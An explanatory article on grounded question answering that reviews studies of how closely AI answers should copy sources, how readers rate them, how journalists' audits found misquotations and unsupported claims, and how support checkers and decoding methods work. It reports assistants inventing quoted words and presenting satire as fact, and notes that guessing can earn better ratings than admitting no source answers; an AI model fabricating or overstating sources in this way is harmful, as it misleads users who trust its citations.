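Simplification was the only case where usefulness rose steadily from quoted to paraphrased to entailed answers. Few web pages are written for eight-year-olds, so 71.8% of the less useful quoted answers had an unsuitable style. For example, the quoted answer to a child's question about the Episcopal Church used the words "bicameral" and "synodical". The paraphrased answer replaced such words, and the entailed answer also compared the church to a big team.

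But the answer overstated the source while simplifying it. It ended by claiming that the church's members work together "to make sure everyone agrees". The source mentions only an emphasis on shared authority, and people can share authority without always agreeing. Worledge and colleagues give this answer as an example of the entailed level, which allows no new claims.

### What the ratings leave out

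The annotators in this study judged usefulness without checking whether the answers were true, and the researchers acknowledge that many wouldn't have known enough to check. Unsupported text could therefore score well. The annotators judged Gemini's answers about as fluent and useful as the entailed ones, even though the citations fully supported few of Gemini's sentences.

One query asked who plays Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*. The quoted answer described the role and the award it won but left out the actor's name. The free answer correctly named Elaine Stritch. If GPT-4 had supplied the wrong name, the answer would have looked just as useful.

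Much of the gain came at the entailed level, where the writer is not allowed to add anything. Readers liked free writing mostly because it was short, suited them and reached a conclusion, and a writer can do all of this without inventing anything.

More recent votes also suggest that readers respond to signs of support without checking the support itself. In spring 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. They gathered 12,652 votes and fitted a model of this form:

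$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \beta d)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two systems, $d$ is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. If $\beta$ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often.

The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had nearly the same one, 0.273. This gives no sign that voters could tell supporting citations from irrelevant ones, but these are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked.

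Only 19.3% of the questions asked for a simple fact. The rest called for things like analysis, recommendations or explanation, which a copied sentence can rarely provide. The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong on the simple questions.

Asking readers what they value isn't enough to learn how they judge answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 chatbot responses. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 88.7 on average, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Length, which wasn't covered in the survey, had the strongest association with their ratings of the responses. The data date from late 2023 and cover general chat rather than answers written from documents.

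| Feature of the response | Change in rating (out of 100) per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants also found longer responses more factual, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference to that impression. Still, people who said they cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it, though their stated priorities didn't predict which features of the text they would favor.

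The penalty for refusals is a problem for grounded generation because the right reply is sometimes that no document answers the question. A model that guesses will probably get better ratings than one that gives that reply. Anyone who asks people to compare models trained with different rewards has to allow for this bias too.

### Whether copied text sounds robotic

There is little direct evidence that readers dislike pasted answers because they sound robotic. The studies above measured fluency and usefulness, and a fluent answer can still sound robotic. Worledge and colleagues found that most fluency problems in quoted answers came from awkward joins between quotations. Of the quoted answers with less than the top fluency rating, 91.4% had a paraphrased counterpart that achieved it. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, annotators called many of CTRL's copied replies uncooperative, but they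 were judging whether a reply fitted the conversation, not whether it sounded robotic.

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues paired AI-written answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They asked 100 people which answer in each pair seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse.

| AI-written version | Seemed more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
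|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Revised to remove over-explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% |

Answers that sounded like a machine could still win. The revised answers seemed more human and won slightly more often, but the margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't establish that sounding more human made them more popular. Participants also answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

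None of these answers came from retrieved documents, so the study doesn't show how people react to pasted text. Its results do suggest that an answer might also sound robotic because it explains too laboriously. When asked for more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, whereas the answers that people upvoted on the real sites tended to have more emotion and more memorable phrasing. If users say a system sounds robotic, its builder should find out whether they mean pasted text or laboured explanation, because reducing copying would fix only the pasted text.

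### What journalists find when they check

People who know the subject and open the sources judge answers much more harshly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems in 20% and missing context in 14%.

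Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. In the BBC's own assessments, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The exact rates shouldn't carry too much weight, because all of these systems have since changed and the broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work. There is less reason to doubt the gap between these verdicts and ordinary users' ratings.

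Nieman Lab reported from the BBC's first audit, in February 2025, that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or didn't appear in the cited article. A misquotation may be worse than a loose paraphrase, because readers expect the exact words inside quotation marks and have less reason to check them. It is also one of the easiest errors to prevent, since a program can search the source for each quotation and reject any that it can't find.

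One of Gemini's answers both copied from its sources and invented material. Radio France, one of the participating broadcasters, had asked whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute. Gemini drew on a satirical radio segment, presented its jokes as fact and added words to a line it claimed to quote. The EBU notes that the response also reads as a selection of quotes and claims from its sources, and the Radio France journalist found "zero context, nothing". *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that can get the facts right but still fail on context and judgment.

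Most readers don't check answers the way these journalists did. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 did. According to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

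### Putting the source in front of the reader

If few people will open a link, a system can show the relevant passage next to its answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people, who judged AI-written answers to questions about three science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The same model wrote the answers and the explanations, but the researchers told participants that the explanations came from a different AI.

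| What people could see | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other averages. With 30% of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

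$$\frac{\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but there was a serious difference in the kinds of mistakes they made. People who read the explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers and most of the wrong ones too. Those who saw paragraphs from the article caught about four in five of the wrong answers, but also rejected roughly 16% of the correct ones. The groups trusted their supporting material about equally, but the explanations raised people's trust in the system that had written the answers.

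The test put the explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers' prompt told the model to justify each answer. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people did best with the full article. Even so, the explanations were more reworded text and made people less careful, while the article's own words gave them something to check the answer against.

### Choosing a target

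People seem to choose between search engines and chatbots by how much is at stake. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people in 2024 and analysed the answers of those who had used both. These respondents preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, because they could see where the information came from and consult several sources. They chose chatbots for lower-stakes research because chatbots were convenient and gave personalised answers.

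The researchers' advice is similar. They recommend snippets or quotations where errors could have serious consequences and the source text is already usable, as when a lawyer looks for relevant cases. They recommend free text for brainstorming and creative writing. The hardest cases are those where errors could be just as serious but the source needs rewriting, such as explaining medical records to patients. They suggest the paraphrased or entailed level for these, with an expert checking the result.

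Academic search is another case for staying close to the source, because researchers will read the studies anyway and a summary that misdescribes them is of little use. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, asked two models for reworded summaries of the top five results for ten queries. Three raters found 5 of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries fully correct, and 2 of Llama 4 Scout's. Some of GPT-4o mini's errors were guesses about how a study related to the query, which the prompt had encouraged by asking for that connection. In a trial with 30 people, the summaries seemed to help slightly, but none of the main differences was statistically significant.

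For most grounded answers, the entailed level is the best starting point because it provides much of the gain in usefulness and still rules out unsupported claims. A builder can then move closer to the source in the parts of an answer where the exact wording matters. Worledge and colleagues also suggest quoting the most important information and rewording the rest.

That combination suits the shop well, because the customer needs a conclusion in plain words and the deciding clause exactly as the shop wrote it. A single target for how much of an answer to copy would not be enough, because an answer could meet it by copying the wrong part. The targets below apply the same reasoning to other uses. They are judgments based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them against one another in these settings.

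| Use | Target closeness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wording | A conclusion in the model's own words, followed by an exact quotation of the deciding clause | The customer needs the rule applied to their case, and the exact terms matter if there is a dispute |
| Medical advice | Entailed and concise, but with doses, limits and exceptions kept as the source gives them and the passage shown alongside | Long quotations bury the answer, but a missing condition could cause harm and patients are unlikely to notice it |
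| Legal or academic search | Snippets or quotations, with few added words | Experts will read the source and draw their own conclusions, so they mainly need to find it and check it quickly |
| News | Entailed, with a few quotations that software has matched to the source | Readers need context that strung-together quotations lack, and they trust quotation marks |
| Casual explanation | Entailed, with free rewording and comparisons but no new facts | The source's language is often too difficult and mistakes cost less, though simplifying can still overstate a claim |
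| Brainstorming and creative writing | Free | The user wants ideas that the sources don't contain |

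## Measuring copying, support and naturalness

To find out whether a system meets its target, a builder has to measure how much its answers copy from the passages, how much of each answer the passages support, and how well the answers read. Copying is the easiest to measure because a program can count matching words exactly, but there are several ways to count, and they can give completely different results for the same answer.

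### Counting copied words

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures, coverage and density, to describe how news summaries borrow from articles. A program reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in the source. If it finds one, it marks the run as copied and continues after it. Otherwise it marks the word as new and moves on. If $F$ is the set of copied runs, $|f|$ the number of words in a run and $|S|$ the number of words in the summary, then

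$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the fraction of words that lie in a copied run. Density is the average length of the run each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

Suppose a ten-word answer contains one copied run of six words and one of two. Its coverage is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4)/10 = 4.0. Another ten-word answer with four copied runs of two words each has the same coverage, but its density is only (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/10 = 1.6. The first answer probably contains a good part of a source sentence, while the second may share only stock phrases with the source.

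Coverage is a poor measure of pasting because a run can be a single word. Any long source contains "the", "of" and "can", so almost every answer gets a fairly high score. As Grusky and colleagues point out, a writer can also rearrange a source's words to say something the source doesn't. Density detects pasted text better, but it has no upper limit and grows with the length of the answer. An answer copied in one piece has a density of 10 if it is ten words long and 20 if it is twenty.

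Pham and colleagues avoid these problems by ignoring short matches. Their program converts the answer and the passages to lower case, then slides a five-word window along the answer. A word counts as copied if at least one window containing it also appears in the passages, and the copy share is the fraction of the answer's words that are copied. The answer with runs of six and two words has a copy share of 0.6, and the one with four short runs has a copy share of 0. They also compute a copy share for each sentence in the same way, and call the sentence copied if its share is at least 0.5 and authored if it is lower.

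However, changing one word can break a five-word match. "Opened items are swapped for store credit only" differs from the shop's policy in one word out of eight. The matching runs are only three and four words long, so the copy share is zero and the sentence counts as authored.

The longest common subsequence is better at catching edits like this. It is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides its length by the length of the output, which gives 7/8, or 0.88, for the sentence with "swapped". Because gaps are allowed, a long source will contain many of an answer's ordinary words in the right order by chance, so it's safer to compare each sentence with the single source sentence it most resembles.

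The table applies all four measures to the answers to the headphone customer, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

| Answer | Coverage | Density | Copy share | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Direct | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Invented | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.23 |

Every measure identifies the pasted answer, but none separates the direct answer from the invented one, because both use few of the policy's words. Copy share also gives the paraphrased answer the same score as the direct one, although the paraphrase still leaves the customer to apply the rule. The measures cover only wording, so a builder needs other tools to check whether an answer is right or useful.

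### How a support checker scores a sentence

Support checkers score each sentence from 0 to 1. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of small models built for this job. If $M(D_j, c)$ is the score of sentence $c$ against document $D_j$, the sentence counts as supported when

$$\max_j M(D_j, c) > 0.5$$

In other words, one document has to support the whole sentence.

A sentence can contain several facts, and a checker should reject it if any of them is wrong. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a speaker in an interview predicts that airlines will blame delays on weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another speaker accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A model's summary says that experts disagree with the airlines, without separating the two excuses. Three of the summary's four implied facts are correct, but the checker should still reject it.

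To train a model to detect such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two sentences together. Removing one of the two sentences usually left the claim unsupported. The two versions of each document differ only slightly, so the model can't learn to label them by topic or general resemblance.

Taking the highest score fails when an answer combines facts from several documents. Suppose the returns page gives store credit for opened items and another page says that store credit expires after a year. "Your credit for the headphones will expire after a year" follows from the two pages together, but neither page supports it alone. The builder can join the pages into one text before checking if the result isn't too long for the checker. *MiniCheck* reports that its tests contain few cases with evidence spread over several documents.

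The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the company Vectara, also scores pairs of texts. According to Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* page, the first text is a premise and the second a hypothesis. The order matters because the shop's policy supports "Opened items can get store credit", but that sentence doesn't support the whole policy. HHEM can score a complete answer or one claim at a time, but a single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence is unsupported.

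Researchers usually report a checker's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences it accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Pham and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of Bespoke-MiniCheck, a MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters, at 75% against human labels on RAGTruth.

Suppose a checker correctly classifies 75% of supported sentences and 75% of unsupported ones, and 10 sentences in every 100 are unsupported. It will reject 7.5 of the 10 unsupported sentences and 22.5 of the 90 supported ones. The measured error rate will be 30%, three times the true rate, and three out of four rejections will be mistakes. A checker's scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating each system's error rate.

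*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on several sets of labelled summaries. On whole summaries from RAGTruth, the open version of HHEM reached a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, although its training data included other RAGTruth examples. Bespoke-MiniCheck reached 79.4%, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge consistency, reached 85.1%. On FaithBench, a set of articles chosen because checkers had disagreed about their summaries, no method did better than 68.8%. Newer judge models may well do better on both datasets.

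Tamber and colleagues achieved a large improvement on FaithBench, raising their best judge's balanced accuracy to 84.0%, by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article with people's notes on what was wrong in each. A builder who tests every new version of a system on the same questions can do something similar by having people label a few answers to each question once and reusing the labels.

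The cut-off also needs checking against human labels, because a good value can be hard to guess in advance. MiniCheck's cut-off of 0.5 works reasonably well because most of its scores lie near 0 or 1. For another judge model, Gemma-4-31B, Pham and colleagues chose a cut-off on half of RAGTruth's labelled answers and tested it on the other half. The best rule counted a sentence as an error only if the judge's probability of "Yes" was below 0.00000000035. With that cut-off, the judge's balanced accuracy was 81%.

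### The test for vacuous sentences

A support score can also be high because an answer contains little that could be wrong. Pham and colleagues detect vacuous sentences by running the same checker again with the question in place of the passages. If $g$ is the checker, $q$ the question and $s$ the sentence, then $s$ is vacuous when

$$g(s, q) \geq 0.5$$

Suppose a user asks when a song came out, and the model writes, "The song was released." The passages support this sentence, but the question already implies it. "The song came out in 1994" would pass the test, because the question doesn't contain the year.

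Vacuous sentences are common even in the answers of models not trained on a support score. Pham and colleagues tested four models and found that vacuous sentences made up 20% to 28% of supported authored sentences, averaged over five collections of questions. A builder who counts supported sentences without checking for vacuous ones will therefore overestimate how much information the answers contain.

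The test can go wrong when a user asks for confirmation. If the customer asks, "Is it true that opened items only get store credit?", then "Opened items only get store credit" answers the question, but a checker might judge that the question alone supports it and label it vacuous. A vague sentence can also pass if the question doesn't imply it. So the test finds sentences that repeat what the user said, which is only one way to be uninformative.

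### Do checkers favour copied text?

Checkers accept copied sentences more often than authored ones. On the sampled answers described earlier, Pham and colleagues found that Bespoke-MiniCheck rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. The widest gap for a single model was on ELI5, where the checker rejected 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones.

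This doesn't depend on the five-word window. Pham and colleagues also divided about 22,000 non-vacuous authored sentences into thirds by how closely each resembled the nearest passage sentence. They measured resemblance with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence.

| Authored sentences | Average resemblance | Accepted by Bespoke-MiniCheck | Accepted by a smaller MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
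| Least similar third | 0.27 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Middle third | 0.40 | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Most similar third | 0.57 | 91.4% | 89.2% |

One explanation is that checkers mistake shared words for support. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained to judge entailment tend to accept a sentence that overlaps with its premise. The other explanation is that sentences further from the source contain more errors.

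Human labels show that the second explanation is at least partly right. Pham and colleagues sorted the 131,087 labelled sentences in RAGTruth by copying and found errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

The ratio from human labels is about 6.4, higher than the checker's, but this doesn't show that the checker is unbiased. RAGTruth's answers came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, while the checker scored newer ones. Random mistakes also shrink a ratio. If a checker wrongly rejected three more sentences in every hundred of each kind, the human rates would become 15.2% and 4.9%, a ratio of only 3.1.

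Dreyer and colleagues tested this more directly by having people and automatic checkers rate the same summarization systems. People judged 92.5% of the summaries factual for an older system that copied nearly everything, and 91.2% for BART, which reworded somewhat more. The checker FactCC scored the two systems at 90.7% and 75.9%, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 1.3 points in the human ratings. Another checker, DAE, scored them at 93.3% and 92.6%, very close to the human ratings.

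Even FactCC's scores didn't depend only on how much a system copied. It gave 86.8% to a third system that copied slightly less than BART, though people rated that system at 81.5%, well below BART. Bias toward copying seems to vary between checkers, and these checkers are old, so a builder should test the one they plan to use.

A simple test for bias toward copied wording uses about a hundred sentences that people have confirmed as supported. The builder writes each one twice, once in the source's words and once in fresh words, and compares how often the checker accepts each version. Any drop in acceptance for the fresh wording is bias, because the claims are the same. Changing one fact in each copied version, such as "within 30 days" to "within 60 days", also helps show whether the checker accepts false sentences because their wording is familiar.

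### Comparing systems that copy equally

If copied text is safer and some checkers also overrate it, a method can appear to improve faithfulness merely by making a model copy more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) proposed separating the effect of extra copying from other gains in faithfulness by comparing each method with a control model that copies as much but has no special training for faithfulness.

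To build the controls, they divided the training examples in Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, into four groups by coverage and trained a copy of BART on each group. A model trained on headlines that reuse the article's words learns to reuse them too, so the four models copied to different degrees. Three people judged each model's headlines for 200 articles.

| Control model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
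|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied headlines | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied headlines | 86.9% | 89.2% |

When plotted, these points form a trade-off curve. Faithfulness rises by more than 17 points from one end to the other, and the researchers set out to change only copying. A new method has to score above the curve to show that it does more than copy.

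Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods. One, loss truncation, removes training examples that the model predicts very poorly, since many of these contain unsupported facts. The other trains only on the words that the DAE checker labels as supported. Ladhak and colleagues also built a selector that takes one headline from each control model and picks the least copied one that passes a checker. Straight lines drawn between the control models' results give an estimate of how a control with the same coverage as a given system would perform.

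| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control with the same coverage (estimate) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART, trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Neither published method is more faithful than a control that copies equally, though both beat ordinary BART by at least three points. Comparing them only with ordinary BART would therefore make them look successful. The selector's headlines are barely more faithful than ordinary BART's, but they copy much less, so the selector does beat a control that copies equally.

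With only 200 articles, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, and even the selector's lead is uncertain. Training on supported words did beat the curve on a second collection, WikiHow. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the general lesson that an improvement over a baseline may come entirely from copying. Readers can't tell whether it does unless the researchers report how much both systems copy.

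The curve isn't a fixed limit, either. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four controls, faithfulness reached 98.0% with coverage of just 63.6%. A real system wouldn't have those judgments, but at least one of the models had written a faithful headline for most articles.

In related work, Dreyer and colleagues varied how much a single model copied as it wrote. They combined several measures of overlap into one percentage for rewording and had people judge 600 summaries at each setting. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail fell from 94.8% factual to 76.7% as its rewording rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. They then fitted a straight line for each model to estimate how factual it would be at 50% rewording. The estimates were 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for one trained on XSum, so the same amount of rewording can carry very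 different risks of error.

They also proposed a single score that gives factuality twice the weight of rewording:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{2 \times \text{factuality} + \text{rewording}}{3}$$

This score can rise even when support falls sharply. For the CNN/DailyMail model, it rises from 66.5 at the setting with the most copying to 74.7 at the setting with the least, where almost a quarter of the summaries contain errors. A system that answers medical questions shouldn't be able to offset invented claims with original wording. It's better to report support and copying separately and compare systems at the same level of copying.

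A builder of a question-answering system can get a rough control curve from their existing model by prompting it to stay closer to the passages or further from them, then plotting support against copy share for each prompt. Comparing answers with the same copy share should also cancel much of the checker's bias toward copied text. Some bias will remain because close paraphrases resemble the source despite their low copy share, so the builder should also compare the longest common subsequences.

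### Measuring naturalness

Perplexity is the cheapest measure of fluency. It is based on the probability $p$ that a language model gives to each of an answer's $N$ words, given the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text. Broken grammar and clumsy joins between quotations tend to raise perplexity, so measuring it can help find them.

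However, it can't show whether an answer fits the question. A professional wrote the shop's policy, so an answer pasted from it is fluent. If the scoring model is also given the passages, copied text will score extremely well, because the next word of a sentence in the prompt is easy to predict. A helpful comparison or an unusual product name may lower an answer's score.

Comparing answers with a human-written reference doesn't solve this problem. Dreyer and colleagues raised the rewording of their CNN/DailyMail model from 16.8% to 43.7%, but its overlap with the reference summaries only rose from 41.0 to 41.5. Yet when people were asked about informativeness and coherence, they preferred the more reworded summaries on CNN/DailyMail and the less reworded ones on XSum.

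A model judge can read the question and compare two answers as a person would, but it tends to be biased towards longer answers and answers in a particular position. To reduce the effect of position, Pham and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times.

They also tested their rubric, the written instructions for the judge, before using it on any trained model. They wrote three candidates and tried each on pairs of answers for which they knew what the judge should do.

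| Test pair | What a good judge does | Result for the chosen rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The same content, copied or in the model's own words | Picks each about half the time | Picked the copied version 47.2% of the time |
| An answer with and without a repeated sentence | Doesn't favour the padded one | Picked the padded version 15.5% of the time |
| An answer with and without a planted error | Picks the correct one | Picked the correct version 99.3% of the time |

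These results depend on the judge model as well as the rubric. A second model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, followed the same instructions but picked the copied version 62.9% of the time. Anyone who changes the judge model has to run the tests again.

The rubric's most important instruction for naturalness was to consider the content of the claims and ignore their wording. This is sensible for comparing content fairly, but the judge therefore measured usefulness rather than naturalness, and a stiff answer should tie with a graceful one that has the same facts. If users complain that answers sound pasted, fixing the problem may not improve scores from this rubric.

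To catch what makes pasted text read badly, a rubric for naturalness has to cover whether the answer settles the person's question, applies general rules to their case, has sentences that connect, and uses a tone that suits a reply to them. With such a rubric, the first test in the table needs a different target. If the copied version is a notice about "items" and the other version is addressed to the customer and mentions their headphones, a good judge should clearly prefer the second.

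The judge should probably answer these questions without the passages, because seeing them may lead it to reward familiar wording. But without them it can't detect invented claims, so the answer with the invented refund would get close to full marks. A naturalness score is therefore only useful alongside a support score for the same answer.

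## Changing the balance without a training reward

Designing a training reward to change how much a model invents or copies takes a lot of work, and a builder can try four easier methods first. The easiest is to write a new prompt. The next easiest is to change how the system picks each token, which requires access to the model's probabilities. The other two change the model itself, either by editing its weights or by training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

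### Prompts that ask for copying

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* compares three ways of prompting a model to copy more. In two of them, the model first extracts every relevant sentence word for word, and a program checks the sentences against the source. In the ordering method, the model then only arranges these sentences, so the answer contains no new words. In the linking method, the model can also write transitions of up to 15 words and an optional introduction and conclusion.

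The revising method is looser. The model drafts an answer that reuses the source's wording, a reviewer prompt asks for comments on copying, support and relevance, and the model rewrites the draft. This goes on for up to five rounds, or until the draft's copy score reaches 0.99. The score combines coverage and density:

$$\text{copy score} = 0.6 \times \text{coverage} + \min\left(\frac{\text{density}^{0.25}}{4},\ 0.4\right)$$

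The second term reaches its cap at a density of about 6.6, and an answer at the cap needs coverage of at least 98% to pass. The shop's pasted answer scores 1.0. The direct answer scores 0.37, only slightly more than the invented answer's 0.33, so the reviewer would keep asking for more of the policy's wording.

The researchers tried the methods with four models on three sets of questions, alongside an ordinary prompt that asks for citations. Each cell below gives the average score from two support checkers, out of 100, followed by the GPT-2 perplexity, where lower means more fluent.

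| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with citations | 60.5 / 18.8 | 77.4 / 25.2 | 81.6 / 25.4 | 74.6 / 31.3 |
| Ordering | 87.7 / 47.3 | 91.4 / 29.2 | 91.7 / 34.7 | 91.0 / 40.3 |
| Linking | 89.3 / 52.8 | 82.0 / 20.5 | 86.8 / 33.5 | 80.5 / 32.8 |
| Revising | 87.3 / 21.0 | 88.7 / 21.1 | 90.5 / 22.7 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

Ordering raised the support score by 10 to 27 points but made the text less fluent for every model, as expected when nothing joins the sentences. Revising largely avoided this loss of fluency. Its perplexity was lower than the ordinary prompt's for every model except Mistral-7B, and its support scores were at most 2.7 points below those for ordering.

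For the three larger models, linking produced more fluent answers than ordering, but support was roughly 5 to 10 points lower. This is probably because the model words the transitions itself, and a transition such as "therefore" adds a claim of its own. With Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, a judge model ranked the linked answers worst on all three question sets for forcing unrelated facts together. The model had to link sentences that may have had little to do with each other.

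The size of the gains in support is uncertain because checkers tend to accept copied text more readily. Somewhat reassuringly, the judge model, which compared answers in pairs for altered facts and false links, ranked the revised answers first on average for three of the four models.

Prompting is easy to try, though the revising method can take up to eleven model calls per answer. For the shop, it might be better to prompt for the target answer, a one-sentence reply followed by an exact copy of the deciding clause. The paper doesn't test this prompt, but the prompt would at least include an instruction to give the "No" that the copying methods may leave out.

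### Choosing each token differently

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 0.9. It therefore sometimes takes a less likely token, such as the "still" that could lead the shop's model to generate a promise of a refund.

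Yang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling on FaithDial, a collection of conversations in which each reply should be based on a supplied text. With Llama-2-7B-chat, nucleus sampling made the wording more varied but reduced the share of replies that a judge model rated as faithful from 86.9% to 79.7%. Their method, Collaborative Decoding, is designed to vary the wording without the randomness of sampling.

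At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the source in the prompt and once with only the conversation. Collaborative Decoding mixes the two sets of scores:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\left[w\, z_{\text{with}} + (1-w)\, z_{\text{without}}\right]$$

Here $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the scores with and without the source, $w$ is the weight on the source, and softmax turns the mixture into probabilities. The scores without the source show how the model would reply if it had nothing to copy.

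The weight changes from token to token:

$$w = \frac{\delta\, C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}} + \delta\, C_{\text{with}}} \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H}} \qquad \delta = 3\exp(\text{JSD})$$

$C$ measures the model's confidence. It rises with the probability of the top token, $p_{\max}$, and falls with the entropy $H$, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. The full formula adds a tiny constant to $H$ to avoid dividing by zero. The factor $\delta$ grows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of predictions, so the source gets more weight when they differ more.

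If the two sets of predictions are identical, $\delta$ is 3 and $w$ is 0.75. If they disagree completely but are equally confident, $w$ rises only to between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the logarithm base used in the divergence. Differences in confidence can matter more. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the entropy is 0.5 without the source, but these become 0.3 and 3 with it. If $\delta$ is 4.5, $w$ falls to about 0.51, so learned knowledge counts almost as much as the source just when the two conflict.

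A second step guards against this. It takes the four most probable tokens from the mixture and scores each again. The new score is based 40% on the mixed probability, 30% on how closely the token's internal state resembles that of some token in the source, and 30% on how strongly the token attends to the source. The system then picks the token with the highest score.

| Measure on FaithDial | Greedy | Nucleus | Context-aware | Collaborative |
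|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 31.4 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 35.6 |
| Similarity to the conversation | 57.3 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Creativity in using the source | 30.0 | 34.3 | 21.7 | 29.9 |
| Entailment by the source | 28.5 | 23.4 | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Replies judged faithful | 86.9 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
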